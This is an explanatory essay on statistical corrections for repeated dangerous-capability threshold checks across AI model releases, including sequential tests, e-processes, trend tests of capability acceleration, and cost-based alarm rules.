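In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (May 2026), Kotawala compared five openly available models on four benchmarks, which gives 40 pairwise comparisons. Without a correction, 11 of the 40 had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplied the number of questions needed by about 2.11, and 14 comparisons then had too few. Holm's method would multiply the number by at most that much.

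The factor is lower than it would be in the running example because Kotawala's tests were two-sided, so they counted a difference in either direction. With one-sided tests, correcting for 40 tests would take about 2.4 times as much data, compared with 1.8 times for eight. Once a developer has enough data to correct for a few thresholds, adding more thresholds requires fairly little extra data.

The correction changed three verdicts, all for gaps between 2 and 15 percentage points. It made no difference to the seven comparisons with gaps of 2 points or less, which had too few questions even without it, or to the six with gaps above 15 points. A correction should likewise matter most in the few releases around a threshold crossing, when the developer's checks are already least reliable.

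*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level found at least one false difference in 19.2% of 2,000 simulations, and a Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%. The uncorrected rate was below the 26.5% expected from independent tests because the errors were correlated.

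The paper also compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction. One of those three was no longer significant under another reasonable analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033. A developer should not treat a corrected result that close to the limit as settled.

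*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of methods. Arawjo simulated evaluations in which between 3 and 20 models answered the same questions, with 500 simulated data sets for each combination of conditions. The error rate in the table is the chance of finding at least one false difference when all the models were equally good. Power is the chance of showing that the best model is better than every other, which is much harder than detecting a single threshold crossing.

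| Method | Error rate, pass-or-fail scores | Power, pass-or-fail scores | Error rate, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Max-T | 3.5% | 21.9% | 4.0% | 40.4% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

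The methods that limit the family-wise error rate differed little in power. The best had only about two percentage points more than Bonferroni, even though the models shared questions and resampling could take full advantage of the correlation. Benjamini-Hochberg had five or six points more than Bonferroni. Its low error rate is misleading, however, because it was measured in simulations with no real differences between models, the only case in which limiting the false discovery rate also limits the chance of any false alarm. If some models had really differed, the chance of at least one false alarm could have been much higher.

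Resampling was also less reliable on small tests. With 50 pass-or-fail questions, Westfall-Young's error rate reached 6.9%, and on real benchmark data with 10 questions, Romano-Wolf's was 7.8%. Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for tests with at least 30 questions, and a method by Shaffer for smaller tests or when any group has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures.

Like ordered testing, Shaffer's method uses logical relations between the tests. For example, if models A and B differ, model C cannot be equal to both. After finding the first difference among three models, the method therefore has to allow for only one more false rejection instead of two, so it can use a less strict limit. In the simulations, it had the same error rates as Holm and about one point more power.

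A correction changes what a developer can say about the thresholds that raised no alarm. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), a study of how people label pairs of sentences, drew a conclusion from a test only if the test had at least 80% power at the limit Holm's method set. Otherwise it reported just the estimate and its interval. Under this rule, the hypothetical developer could conclude nothing from a 38-task test that raised no alarm after correction, because its power would be about 50%. The developer would need about 69 tasks per threshold before the lack of an alarm counted as evidence that the model had not exceeded the threshold by about 20 percentage points, or 2.49 standard errors of the 38-task test.

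For studies of harmful capabilities, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends 95% power, lenient corrections, and reporting both raw and corrected p-values. In the running example, 95% power would take about 67 tasks for a single uncorrected test and about 105 with a Bonferroni correction over eight thresholds.

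## Correcting for repeated checks across releases

The corrections for a single release start from a complete list of tests. Holm's method and Benjamini-Hochberg also sort the p-values, so they need every p-value at once. A developer cannot wait for December's results before deciding whether a model tested in March needs stronger safeguards, and it rarely knows how many models it will release.

When a developer checks a threshold again by giving more tasks to a model it has already tested, it is collecting more data on one question, because the model's ability has not changed. When it tests the next release, it is asking a new question about a different model. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, use "sequential testing" for repeated tests of one question and "online testing" for tests of a stream of new questions. A developer can do both by testing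 each model in a series several times. A new snapshot counts as a new model here, since further training can change what it can do.

### More data on one model

Medical researchers often look at a trial's results before it ends so they can stop giving patients the worse treatment. Their rules for these interim looks also suit a developer that scores a model in stages. Suppose the developer plans 39 tasks and looks at the total score after 13, 26 and 39. Using the usual cutoff of 1.645 standard errors each time would raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 10%.

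Pocock's rule uses the same raised cutoff at every look. The O'Brien-Fleming rule sets a very high cutoff at the first look and lowers it as the data accumulate. The table shows both rules' cutoffs for three looks, and the chance that each rule has detected a crossing of 2.49 standard errors (measured on the full test) by each look.

| Tasks completed | Pocock cutoff | Chance of an alarm so far | O'Brien-Fleming cutoff | Chance of an alarm so far |
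|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.99 | 29% | 2.96 | 6% |
| 26 | 1.99 | 55% | 2.09 | 48% |
| 39 | 1.99 | 74% | 1.71 | 79% |

A single look after all 39 tasks would have 80% power, and the O'Brien-Fleming rule loses almost none of it. Pocock's rule loses six percentage points but is much more likely to raise an alarm early. That could be worthwhile when each task is slow, as in a trial where people spend several weeks planning an attack with the model's help. These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough with only 13 tasks. For a rule-out test, the developer reverses the signs, and the rules then limit the chance of wrongly clearing a model after several looks.

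Both rules fix the number of looks in advance. Alpha spending is more flexible, because it fixes only how much of the 5% error rate the developer may use by the time a given share of the data is in. With a curve that imitates O'Brien-Fleming, the developer may use a total of 0.07% after a third of the tasks, 1.6% after two thirds and 5% at the end. It can look whenever it likes as long as it stays on the curve, but it must still fix the total amount of data in advance. If the final score falls just short of the cutoff and the developer adds 20 tasks, it has none of the 5% left for another test.

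### Betting against the starting assumption

An e-process avoids this limit. It is an e-value that the tester updates after every result, and if the starting assumption is true, its average is at most 1 no matter when the tester stops. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the starting assumption, at odds that would be fair if the assumption were true. Fair bets make no money on average, so a large gain is evidence that the assumption is false.

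Suppose a model exactly at the threshold would pass half of the tasks, and the developer worries about a model that would pass 70%. Each pass multiplies the money by 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, and each failure multiplies it by 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. For a model that passes half of the tasks, the average multiplier is 1. A model that passes 14 of its first 20 tasks turns $1 into $5.18. If it passes 14 of the next 20, the total rises to $26.88.

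The developer raises an alarm if the money ever reaches $20, which is 1 divided by the 5% significance level. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this happening for a model at or below the threshold is at most 5%, however many tasks it attempts. If the betting stops when the money reaches $20, the average outcome for such a model is still at most $1. If the chance of reaching $20 is p, that average is also at least $20 × p, so p can be at most 1/20.

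The developer can therefore check the result after each task, stop at any time, and add 20 more tasks because the result was close. This flexibility reduces statistical power. On a fixed test of 38 tasks, 25 passes are enough to raise an alarm, but the gambler needs 27 passes to end with $20. A model with a true pass rate of 70% gets 27 or more about half the time. The developer would usually have to add tasks to match the fixed test's power.

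People who look for weaknesses in an AI system often work without a fixed plan, choosing each case based on the last answer and stopping after 10 to 50 cases. Zhou and colleagues applied e-processes to this kind of testing, which ordinary statistics handles badly. They defined a weakness as a group of inputs, at least 5% of the total, on which the system's accuracy falls below a target. They then ran two e-processes together. One tests the assumption that no such group exists, and the system fails the audit if that assumption is rejected. The other tests the assumption that the auditor's strategy will find such a group, and the system passes if that assumption is rejected. The two assumptions are never both true, so running both tests requires no correction.

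Zhou and colleagues also proved that the test for passing cannot have useful power until the auditor has used a minimum number of cases, set in advance, though a system can fail before then. In simulations with science questions, an auditor who knew where the weakness was could detect it in as few as 15 to 25 cases. The researchers also audited a real program that extracts facts about patients' lives from clinical notes. Its agreement with human readers ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the automatic auditor learned to focus on the worst categories without being told which they were.

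In the same simulations, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often missed the system's weakness, and when they did, their tests often passed the system. The verdict was mathematically correct because it concerned only that auditor's strategy. A developer that adapted the method to search for dangerous skills would have the same problem, since a pass from a weak tester is little evidence about the model.

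E-processes also don't correct for the number of questions being tested. A developer that ran one for each of eight thresholds would have to raise an alarm only when one reached 160, instead of 20, to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%. Each new model raises new questions, so its e-processes start again at 1.

### A new model each time

Some medical trials also add new questions over time. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (Robertson and Wason, 2018) describes STAMPEDE, a British trial of prostate cancer treatments that started with five comparisons in 2005 and has added treatments since. Researchers in such a trial decide on each treatment when its results are ready, without knowing how many more will follow.

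The simplest solution is to divide 5% among an endless series of tests, giving each a smaller share than the last. One such series sets the significance level of test t at

alpha_t = 0.05 × 6 / (π² × t²)

The shares add up to 5%, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. In the running example, with one threshold checked at each release and a crossing of 2.49 standard errors, the levels and power are as follows.

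| Release | Significance level | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 52% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 41% |
| 6 | 0.08% | 26% |
| 12 | 0.02% | 15% |

The twelfth release comes at the end of the second year. Each model is usually more capable than the last, so a crossing is more likely then than at the start, but the developer has already used most of its false-positive budget on models that probably posed little danger. If the twelfth model is the first to cross the threshold and the next five are equally far above it, there is a 44% chance that all six checks miss the crossing. Without any correction, that chance is less than 1 in 10,000.

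### Earning back the budget

Online false discovery rate methods address this decline by rewarding alarms. Each new alarm makes room for a little more error later. Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, treats the error budget as money:

1. The developer starts with a sum, say 0.05.
2. A test at significance level a costs a / (1 − a). A test at 1% costs 0.0101.
3. If the test raises no alarm, the money is gone. After one quiet test at 1%, the developer has 0.0399.
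4. If the test raises an alarm, the developer gets back the cost and earns 0.05 more. An alarm on the second test would therefore leave 0.0899.
5. The developer can never spend more than it has. After four quiet tests at 1%, it has 0.0096 left and cannot afford a fifth at that level.

LORD, a later method, also specifies how much of the error allowance to use on each test. It divides the starting allowance, and the amount added after each alarm, over future tests according to a fixed schedule of shares that add up to 1. In the improved version, LORD++, the starting allowance and the amount added after the first alarm total 0.05, and each later alarm adds 0.05. The first alarm adds less because the false discovery rate is calculated by dividing by the number of alarms, or by 1 if there are none, so the first alarm doesn't increase the divisor.

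Suppose the developer starts with 0.025 and uses the same declining shares as before, 6 / (π² × t²). If there are no alarms in the first eleven releases, the level at the twelfth is 0.01%, half that of the plain declining budget, and power is 11%. If the twelfth check raises an alarm, the reward of 0.025 starts a new schedule, and the level at the thirteenth release rises to 1.5%, with 63% power.

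This reward comes too late to help with a single threshold, because the developer earns it by detecting the crossing it was looking for. Later models will probably also be above the threshold, and each will raise an alarm that adds another 0.05 to the error budget without providing new information. Putting all eight thresholds in one stream would let an alarm in biology make tests of manipulation more sensitive, but thresholds already declared crossed would also make false alarms more likely at the others, as they can with Benjamini-Hochberg. The developer should stop counting a threshold once it has declared a crossing.

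In simulations by Robertson and colleagues with streams of 1,000 tests, a declining error budget detected fewer than 20% of the real effects, however common they were. LORD++ detected many more unless real effects were very rare, though always fewer than Benjamini-Hochberg, which uses all the p-values at once. Testing without correction produced a false discovery rate of up to 65% when only 1% of the tests had real effects. A developer with 48 checks a year and perhaps one or two new crossings would have far fewer chances to regain error budget through discoveries than these simulated streams did.

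The methods' main guarantees also require independent p-values, but a mistake about one model often carries over to the next. A version of LORD works for dependent tests, but it uses smaller significance levels.

### Keeping some power for later releases

A developer can keep more power if it stops promising to hold the 5% limit over an unlimited number of releases. The simplest change is to plan for a limited number. With 12 planned releases and equal shares, each check gets 0.42%. If the developer decides after six releases that it will need 18 in all, it can divide the remaining half of the 5% among the other 12, at 0.21% each. Robertson and Wason suggest the same adjustment for LORD.

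The developer could also renew the budget every year. With six releases a year, each would get 0.83%, and the chance of a false alarm at a given threshold would be at most 5% per year. Another method, called decaying memory, gives old checks less weight over time. If each check counts 20% less at every later release, the developer can test at 1% indefinitely, because 0.01 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) never exceeds 0.05.

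A fourth option is to leave checks that were not close to the threshold out of the correction. The ADDIS method does this by ignoring any test with a p-value above 0.5 and doubling the other p-values to compensate. A model one standard error below a threshold gives a p-value above 0.5 in 84% of checks. If the first eleven models were each one standard error below, only about two of their checks would count, and the twelfth release would be roughly the third test in the series.

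The table compares these options at the twelfth release, for one threshold.

| Rule | Level | Power | What it keeps to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5% | 80% | Chance of a false alarm at each check |
| Declining budget | 0.02% | 15% | Chance of any false alarm, ever |
| Declining budget, ignoring p-values above 0.5 | About 0.17% | About 33% | Chance of any false alarm, ever |
| Equal shares of 12 releases | 0.42% | 44% | Chance of any false alarm in two years |
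| Budget renewed each year | 0.83% | 54% | Chance of any false alarm in a year |
| Decaying memory | 1% | 56% | Expected false alarms, with older ones counting less |

With eight thresholds, renewing the budget yearly would allow at most 0.4 false alarms a year on average, compared with 2.4 without a correction. Yearly renewal is easier to explain than decaying memory and almost as powerful. But it still misses nearly half of the crossings of the size that matters, because each check uses only the newest score.

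### Pooling the evidence and looking for a change

Capability rarely falls from one flagship model to the next. If the latest model is below a threshold, the earlier ones were almost certainly below it too, so their scores are also evidence about whether the latest model has crossed it.

Suppose four successive models are each 1.245 standard errors above a threshold. A check on one model has a 34% chance of raising an alarm. The average of the four scores has half the standard error of a single score, so it is 2.49 of its own standard errors above the threshold, and the chance of an alarm rises to 80%. But averaging can also hide a crossing. If the first three models are exactly at the threshold and only the fourth is 2.49 standard errors above it, averaging all four lowers the chance of an alarm from the 80% of checking the fourth alone to 34%.

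The developer therefore has to look for a change point, the release at which the scores began to run high. Zhou and colleagues use an e-process for a similar purpose, dividing the gambler's money among all possible starting points. The developer could split $1 equally among the year's six releases and start betting each share at its own release.

Suppose the first five scores are 0.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.5 standard errors above the threshold. None reaches the cutoff of 1.645, so separate checks would raise no alarm at any of these releases. If the bets are designed for a model 1.5 standard errors above the threshold, the developer has $3.07 after three releases, $10.12 after four and $30.82 after five, which is enough to raise an alarm. The money first bet at the second release earns the most.

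The 5% guarantee depends on the errors being independent from one release to the next. If the developer reuses the same 38 tasks, and those tasks happen to suit its models, every score will be too high and the bets will include the same luck five times. The developer must also leave out smaller, cheaper models, such as Claude Sonnet 5, which may be less capable than earlier ones. It also needs a common scale, which is hard to maintain when models keep reaching the top of the tests.

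### Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic has built such a scale for its own models, called the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one number. A statistical method called item response theory estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model can get a score without taking every test. According to Anthropic, the calibration covered about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks in April 2026. The score of Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, is fixed at 130.

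To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It includes only models that advanced its own frontier. When it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, it tried three dates, one for each of the three previous models, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. A developer that chose the date after seeing these results could have reported that the rate of improvement had less than doubled or that it had more than quadrupled.

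Anthropic reported the whole range. It also refitted the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend at first, which is a sensible check on false alarms from repeated testing. The company accepted that progress had sped up before Mythos Preview but decided that the model had not crossed its threshold, mainly because, in daily use, it did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also gave reasons to think that AI had not caused a doubling. The people responsible for the gains said AI had not helped them much. Staff estimated that the new model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, partly because research also needs computing power. Anthropic was less confident in its decision about the threshold than it had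 been for any earlier model.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler trend test that all companies could use. A model crosses the threshold if its company's index has risen at least five times as fast as a fixed baseline over at least three months. The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement. Three months at five times the normal rate adds 12 months of progress, as much as Anthropic's doubled rate adds in a year. The baseline has to stay fixed because a steady acceleration might never count as a break if the baseline rose with recent progress.

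The researchers applied the test to Mythos Preview using scores they read off Anthropic's chart:

- **Baseline.** The index rose from 122 for Claude 3 Opus to 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year.
- **Recent rate.** Claude Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, so they went back to Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145. Mythos Preview scored 161, a gain of 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year.
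- **Verdict.** The ratio is 2.66, so the model did not cross the threshold. It would have needed a score of about 175.

Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 instead gives a ratio of 3.29, which is also below five. The test doesn't account for errors in the scores, but one can estimate their effect from the intervals Anthropic published in September for three later models.

| Model | AECI score | 95% interval |
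|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

If the earlier scores were about as uncertain and their errors were independent, the ratio of 2.66 would have a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 3.8. That rules out a fivefold rate but not a normal doubling or slightly less. For the 61-day comparison, the interval would be about 0.7 to 5.9, so the same errors could produce a false alarm. The three-month minimum keeps noise between two closely spaced releases from triggering the test.

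Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot determine whether AI caused the speedup, but they argue that much faster progress would call for extra precautions whatever the cause. The test also measures only past progress, and Mythos Preview could not have contributed to the gains that produced it. Any help it gave to later research would show up only in later scores.

By September, Anthropic had more of those scores, and Mythos 5.1 was above the old trend line by about the same margin as other recent models of its class. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward", and that the pace had since returned to normal. A one-time shift and a lasting acceleration would both produce a jump, but only an acceleration would keep widening the gap from the old trend line.

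The published figures are too imprecise to distinguish the baseline rate of improvement from a doubled rate. Mythos 5.1 came out 84 days after Mythos 5 and scored 2.5 points higher. The baseline of 16.4 points a year implies a gain of 3.8 points in that time, and a doubled rate implies 7.5. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 3.6 points if the errors are independent, so the observed gain is consistent with either rate. At that precision, two models would have to be released about six and a half months apart for a comparison to have 80% power to detect a doubling. Anthropic says that its indicators lag and that it would have difficulty measuring very recent acceleration.

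In November, METR estimated that the rate had risen to 1.9 times its earlier level. It put the change point in October 2025, six months before Mythos Preview, and treated the change as a lasting increase in speed. Lorica notes that METR's data included unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration but thought other factors had probably influenced the speedup in late 2025. Anthropic and METR could both be partly right if human research caused the first jump and AI sustained the pace afterward.

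The next model gave some support to METR's reading. In observations dated September 23, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. Fable 5.1, the same model as Mythos 5.1, had come out only three weeks earlier. METR based its judgement mainly on a single machine learning task and on information from Anthropic, and it thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research.

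## Whether to correct when a miss costs more than a false alarm

All of these corrections reduce false alarms but let more real crossings go undetected. Bonferroni over eight thresholds cuts power from 80% to 50%. A developer that regards a missed crossing as much worse than a false alarm may therefore prefer not to correct. Statisticians disagree about when correction is appropriate. Of the 18 articles classified in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* (Hoffmann, Lemster et al., 2026), five advise against correcting, eleven favor it in certain cases, and two favor it generally.

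### The case against correcting

Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argued that a correction reduces errors only where there is no real effect and adds errors wherever there is one. Routine correction also assumes that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe, which Rothman called the "universal null hypothesis". He thought this assumption undermined empirical science, which looks for regular laws in nature, and that scientists who are too afraid of false leads would miss important findings.

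Capability checks fit this argument fairly well, because flagship models keep improving and a developer has little reason to assume a high score is due to luck.

But Rothman's claim that not correcting leads to fewer errors holds only if enough of the effects are real. Suppose 10% of the hypothetical developer's checks concern a real crossing and the rest concern models just below a threshold. Without correction, it can expect 4.5 false alarms and 2 misses per 100 checks, a total of 6.5 errors. With Bonferroni, it can expect 0.6 false alarms and 5 misses, a total of 5.6 errors. Not correcting gives fewer errors only if more than about 13% of the checks concern real crossings. If one miss counts as much as ten false alarms, not correcting is better when more than 1.4% of them do.

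Frane, in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* (2019), objects to the idea that corrections matter only under the universal null hypothesis. Bonferroni provides strong control, meaning that it limits the chance of any false alarm whichever thresholds the model has crossed, so a developer can use it without believing that its model is below all of them. This answers Rothman's philosophical complaint but not the complaint that correction reduces power.

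In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT recommend 95% power and lenient corrections because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. They study harmful uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with a model's help than without it. They think overlooking a model that helps an attacker past a catastrophic threshold is worse than raising a false alarm, so safety studies should reverse behavioral science's usual priority of avoiding false alarms. They would design each study to detect the smallest uplift that matters for safety, such as a fivefold improvement. If a study found no significant uplift, the researchers would still have to show that any uplift was smaller than a limit they had set in advance.

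Publishing both raw and corrected p-values, as they also advise, lets readers judge for themselves. But at the release where Bonferroni reduced six alarms to one, the developer would still have to decide whether to strengthen its safeguards at the other five thresholds, and the word "lenient" doesn't specify a cutoff for that decision.

### The case for correcting

False alarms also do harm. OpenAI's alarm about Astra's hacking ability proved correct, but a false one would have disrupted the company's work just as much. A false alarm could also keep classifier guards in place for years, and these guards can block harmless biology questions from students, doctors and vaccine researchers.

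False alarms may also make people less willing to act on later ones. If 10% of checks concern real crossings, 36% of the alarms in the running example are false without a correction, compared with 10% after a Bonferroni correction. An employee who has seen a third of past alarms prove false has good reason to doubt the next one, especially just before a launch.

A developer can usually reverse a false alarm after more testing, but it may not be able to undo the harm from a missed threshold crossing. Larger tests reduce false alarms without causing more misses. The case for correcting is therefore strongest when tests are hard to enlarge and an alarm immediately triggers expensive measures that the developer can't easily withdraw.

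Incentives can also be a reason to correct. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, point out that anyone who makes more decisions is more likely to make at least one mistake, which is no reason in itself to change how they make each decision. They model a regulator that sets the rules for drug trials and a company that pays for the trials and profits from positive results. If testing more drugs costs the company nothing extra, it can profit from false positives alone by testing enough drugs, so the regulator should apply a full Bonferroni correction. If each additional drug costs as much to test as the first, the company has no incentive to test more drugs just for the false positives, and the regulator needs no correction.

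Real costs are somewhere in between. Using published data on the costs of clinical trials, Viviano and colleagues calculated that if 5% is the right significance level for one test, the right level is 3.2% for two tests and 2.6% for three, and never falls below 1.4%, however many tests there are. A standard correction would set the level at about 2.5% for two tests and 1.7% for three, and the level would keep falling toward zero as more tests were added.

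An AI developer, by contrast, gains nothing from a rule-in alarm, so it has no reason to run extra tests in the hope of getting one. It wants a verdict of "not crossed", which lets it release the model without new safeguards. The incentive argument therefore supports stricter standards for clearing a model but not for raising an alarm, particularly if the developer can easily rerun a test until the model passes.

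### Correcting only for joint conclusions

Several statisticians take a middle position, in which the need for a correction depends on what someone concludes from the tests. Bender and Lange (2001), in *Adjusting for multiple testing*, require a correction in confirmatory studies whenever researchers combine several results into one final conclusion or decision. They do not strictly require a correction in exploratory studies, where researchers have no main hypothesis fixed in advance. A correction can't validate a hypothesis that the data suggested, so they would label such findings exploratory and test them again in a new study.

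Rubin, whose position Hoffmann and colleagues summarize, distinguishes three ways of using the results. The developer needs no correction if each of the eight verdicts affects only the safeguards for its own threshold. It does need one if any single alarm is enough to delay the whole release. It needs none if it clears a model only when the model passes all eight rule-out tests, as the intersection-union proof shows.

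Hoffmann and colleagues think that companies can exploit both positions. Suppose a drug company tests three doses and only the third produces a significant result. The company can market that dose without a correction by saying that it tested three separate hypotheses and made three separate decisions, even though it would have marketed any dose that happened to do well. Their rule is to correct if and only if researchers emphasize some results more because of their small p-values. Raising an alarm is a form of emphasis, so under this rule a developer would correct its rule-in tests even if it treated each threshold separately.

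That rule guards against researchers who want significant results. A developer that prefers no alarms can exploit the correction. By calling its eight thresholds one family, it could reduce six alarms to one and present the change as statistical rigor. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't help when someone runs a test hoping to find nothing, as often happens with drug safety. For these cases they suggest equivalence tests, which require evidence that a difference is small.

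### Partial pooling

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, reject the choice between correcting and not correcting. They doubt that any real effect is exactly zero, and worry more about getting the direction of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size. They put all the effects into one model that treats them as draws from a common distribution, instead of widening the uncertainty around each result. This method, called partial pooling, moves each estimate toward the overall average, and moves the noisiest estimates furthest.

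Gelman and colleagues use the example of a program of home visits and child care for premature and low-birth-weight infants, which ran at eight sites. The effect was significant at seven sites when each was tested separately, at five after a Bonferroni correction, and at six with a false discovery rate method. Partial pooling brings the eight estimates closer together, which makes extreme results less likely to mislead, and they argue that it does this without the usual loss of power.

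The eight p-values from the earlier release show how pooling could affect capability checks. They correspond to scores between 0.25 standard errors below the threshold and 3.09 above it, with an average of 1.75 above. The scores vary only slightly more than they would by chance if the AI model were equally far above all eight thresholds, so simple pooling moves all eight estimates close to the average. It puts the AI model about 1.6 standard errors above the higher manipulation threshold, even though the model scored below it.

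That estimate is hard to believe, because the eight thresholds measure different abilities, while the eight sites ran the same program. Gelman and colleagues allow for known differences between groups, and giving the lower and higher thresholds separate averages reduces the estimate to about 1.1, still well above the observed score. Pooling makes more sense for results that measure nearly the same thing, such as one set of tasks run under several prompting set-ups.

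### How drug regulators treat safety

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a trial can appear to show a benefit that a drug doesn't have, or fail to detect a side effect. The FDA's rules are strictest about the first mistake. Its 2022 guidance on trials with multiple outcomes aims to prevent false conclusions in a drug's favor. According to an FDA summary of the guidance, exploratory outcomes need no correction because companies generally don't use them to support definitive conclusions.

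For side effects, the FDA also follows *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), an international guideline known as ICH E9. Under this guideline, companies should always consider a correction when they set out to confirm a claim. Safety is harder to test formally, because a drug can have a huge range of side effects, some unforeseeable, and trials generally have too little power to detect them. The guideline therefore recommends describing the safety data, adding confidence intervals where they help, and sometimes using p-values to flag differences that deserve attention. If a company does run formal safety tests, a correction is appropriate, but a miss ("the Type II error") "is usually of more concern".

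The FDA's 2022 guidance is a little stricter. It applies the same principles to safety outcomes that a company tests as formal hypotheses set in advance, but it does not cover other safety analyses.

A dangerous ability in an AI model is more like a drug's side effect than its benefit, and a verdict of "not crossed" resembles a claim that the drug is safe. By analogy, a developer would not correct its alarms for multiple comparisons, but would hold its claims of safety to a stricter standard. The analogy is weaker if an alarm triggers safeguards automatically, because a flagged side effect usually leads to further investigation, which is much less drastic than withdrawing the drug.

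### A rule based on costs

All these positions depend on how bad each error is, but few include a numerical estimate. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) distinguishes methods for weighing evidence from methods for choosing an action. Choosing an action requires stating the options, the losses and the acceptable error rates.

A developer that has received a score can either raise an alarm or not. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, given the score and everything else the developer knows. If it raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Raising an alarm is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which means when

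p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should raise an alarm whenever the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

To find the evaluation cutoff, suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that the model is 2.49 standard errors above the threshold and a 90% chance that it is just below. The odds of a crossing are then 1 to 9. Raising an alarm and staying silent are equally bad in expectation when those odds are 1 to 50, which requires a score 0.18 times as likely for a model that has crossed as for one that hasn't (9/50). A score z standard errors above the threshold is e^(2.49z − 3.09) times as likely, which equals 0.18 when z is about 0.55. With that cutoff, the developer detects 97% of crossings and raises an alarm for 29% of models just below the threshold, so the best alpha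 is about 0.29.

The next table shows the results of 100 such checks, in 10 of which the model has crossed the threshold. The last column counts the harm from a false alarm as 1 and the harm from a miss as 50.

| Rule | Alpha | Power | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based cutoff | 29% | 97% | 26 | 0.3 | 39 |
| Alarm at every check | 100% | 100% | 90 | 0 | 90 |
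| No correction | 5% | 80% | 4.5 | 2 | 105 |
| Bonferroni for eight thresholds | 0.625% | 50% | 0.6 | 5 | 253 |

With these losses for misses and false alarms, the usual 5% test does worse than raising an alarm every time without testing. The Bonferroni correction leads to more than six times the loss of the best rule.

The number of checks does not appear in the formula. If losses add up, the total expected loss is the sum of the expected losses from the separate checks, and each of those depends only on its own cutoff. Adding a ninth threshold would therefore leave the best cutoffs for the other eight unchanged. This is true even if the errors are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

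The result at one threshold can still matter at another if it changes p, the probability that the model has the second capability. For example, a high score in cyberattacks might make it more likely that the model can automate research. Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, argue that the frequentist framework cannot separate relevant corrections from irrelevant ones, and that a Bayesian one can.

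One can also work backward from a cutoff to find how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, to justify it. With a 10% prior chance of crossing, a 5% level is best if a miss is about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, while Bonferroni over eight thresholds is best if a false alarm is about 2.5 times as bad as a miss. A developer that uses Bonferroni may never have considered whether it agrees with that weighting.

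Even when a miss is worse than a false alarm, a looser test is not always better. With 67 tasks instead of 38, the best alpha for a crossing of the same size falls to 13%, with 98% power. With 152 tasks, the best alpha is 1.6%, stricter than the usual 5%, with 99.8% power. In *Justify Your Alpha*, Maier and Lakens warn that in a very powerful study, a p-value just under 0.05 can be more likely when there is no effect than when there is one. On the 152-task test, a score just above the usual cutoff is about 66 times more likely from a model just below the threshold than from one 20 percentage points above it.

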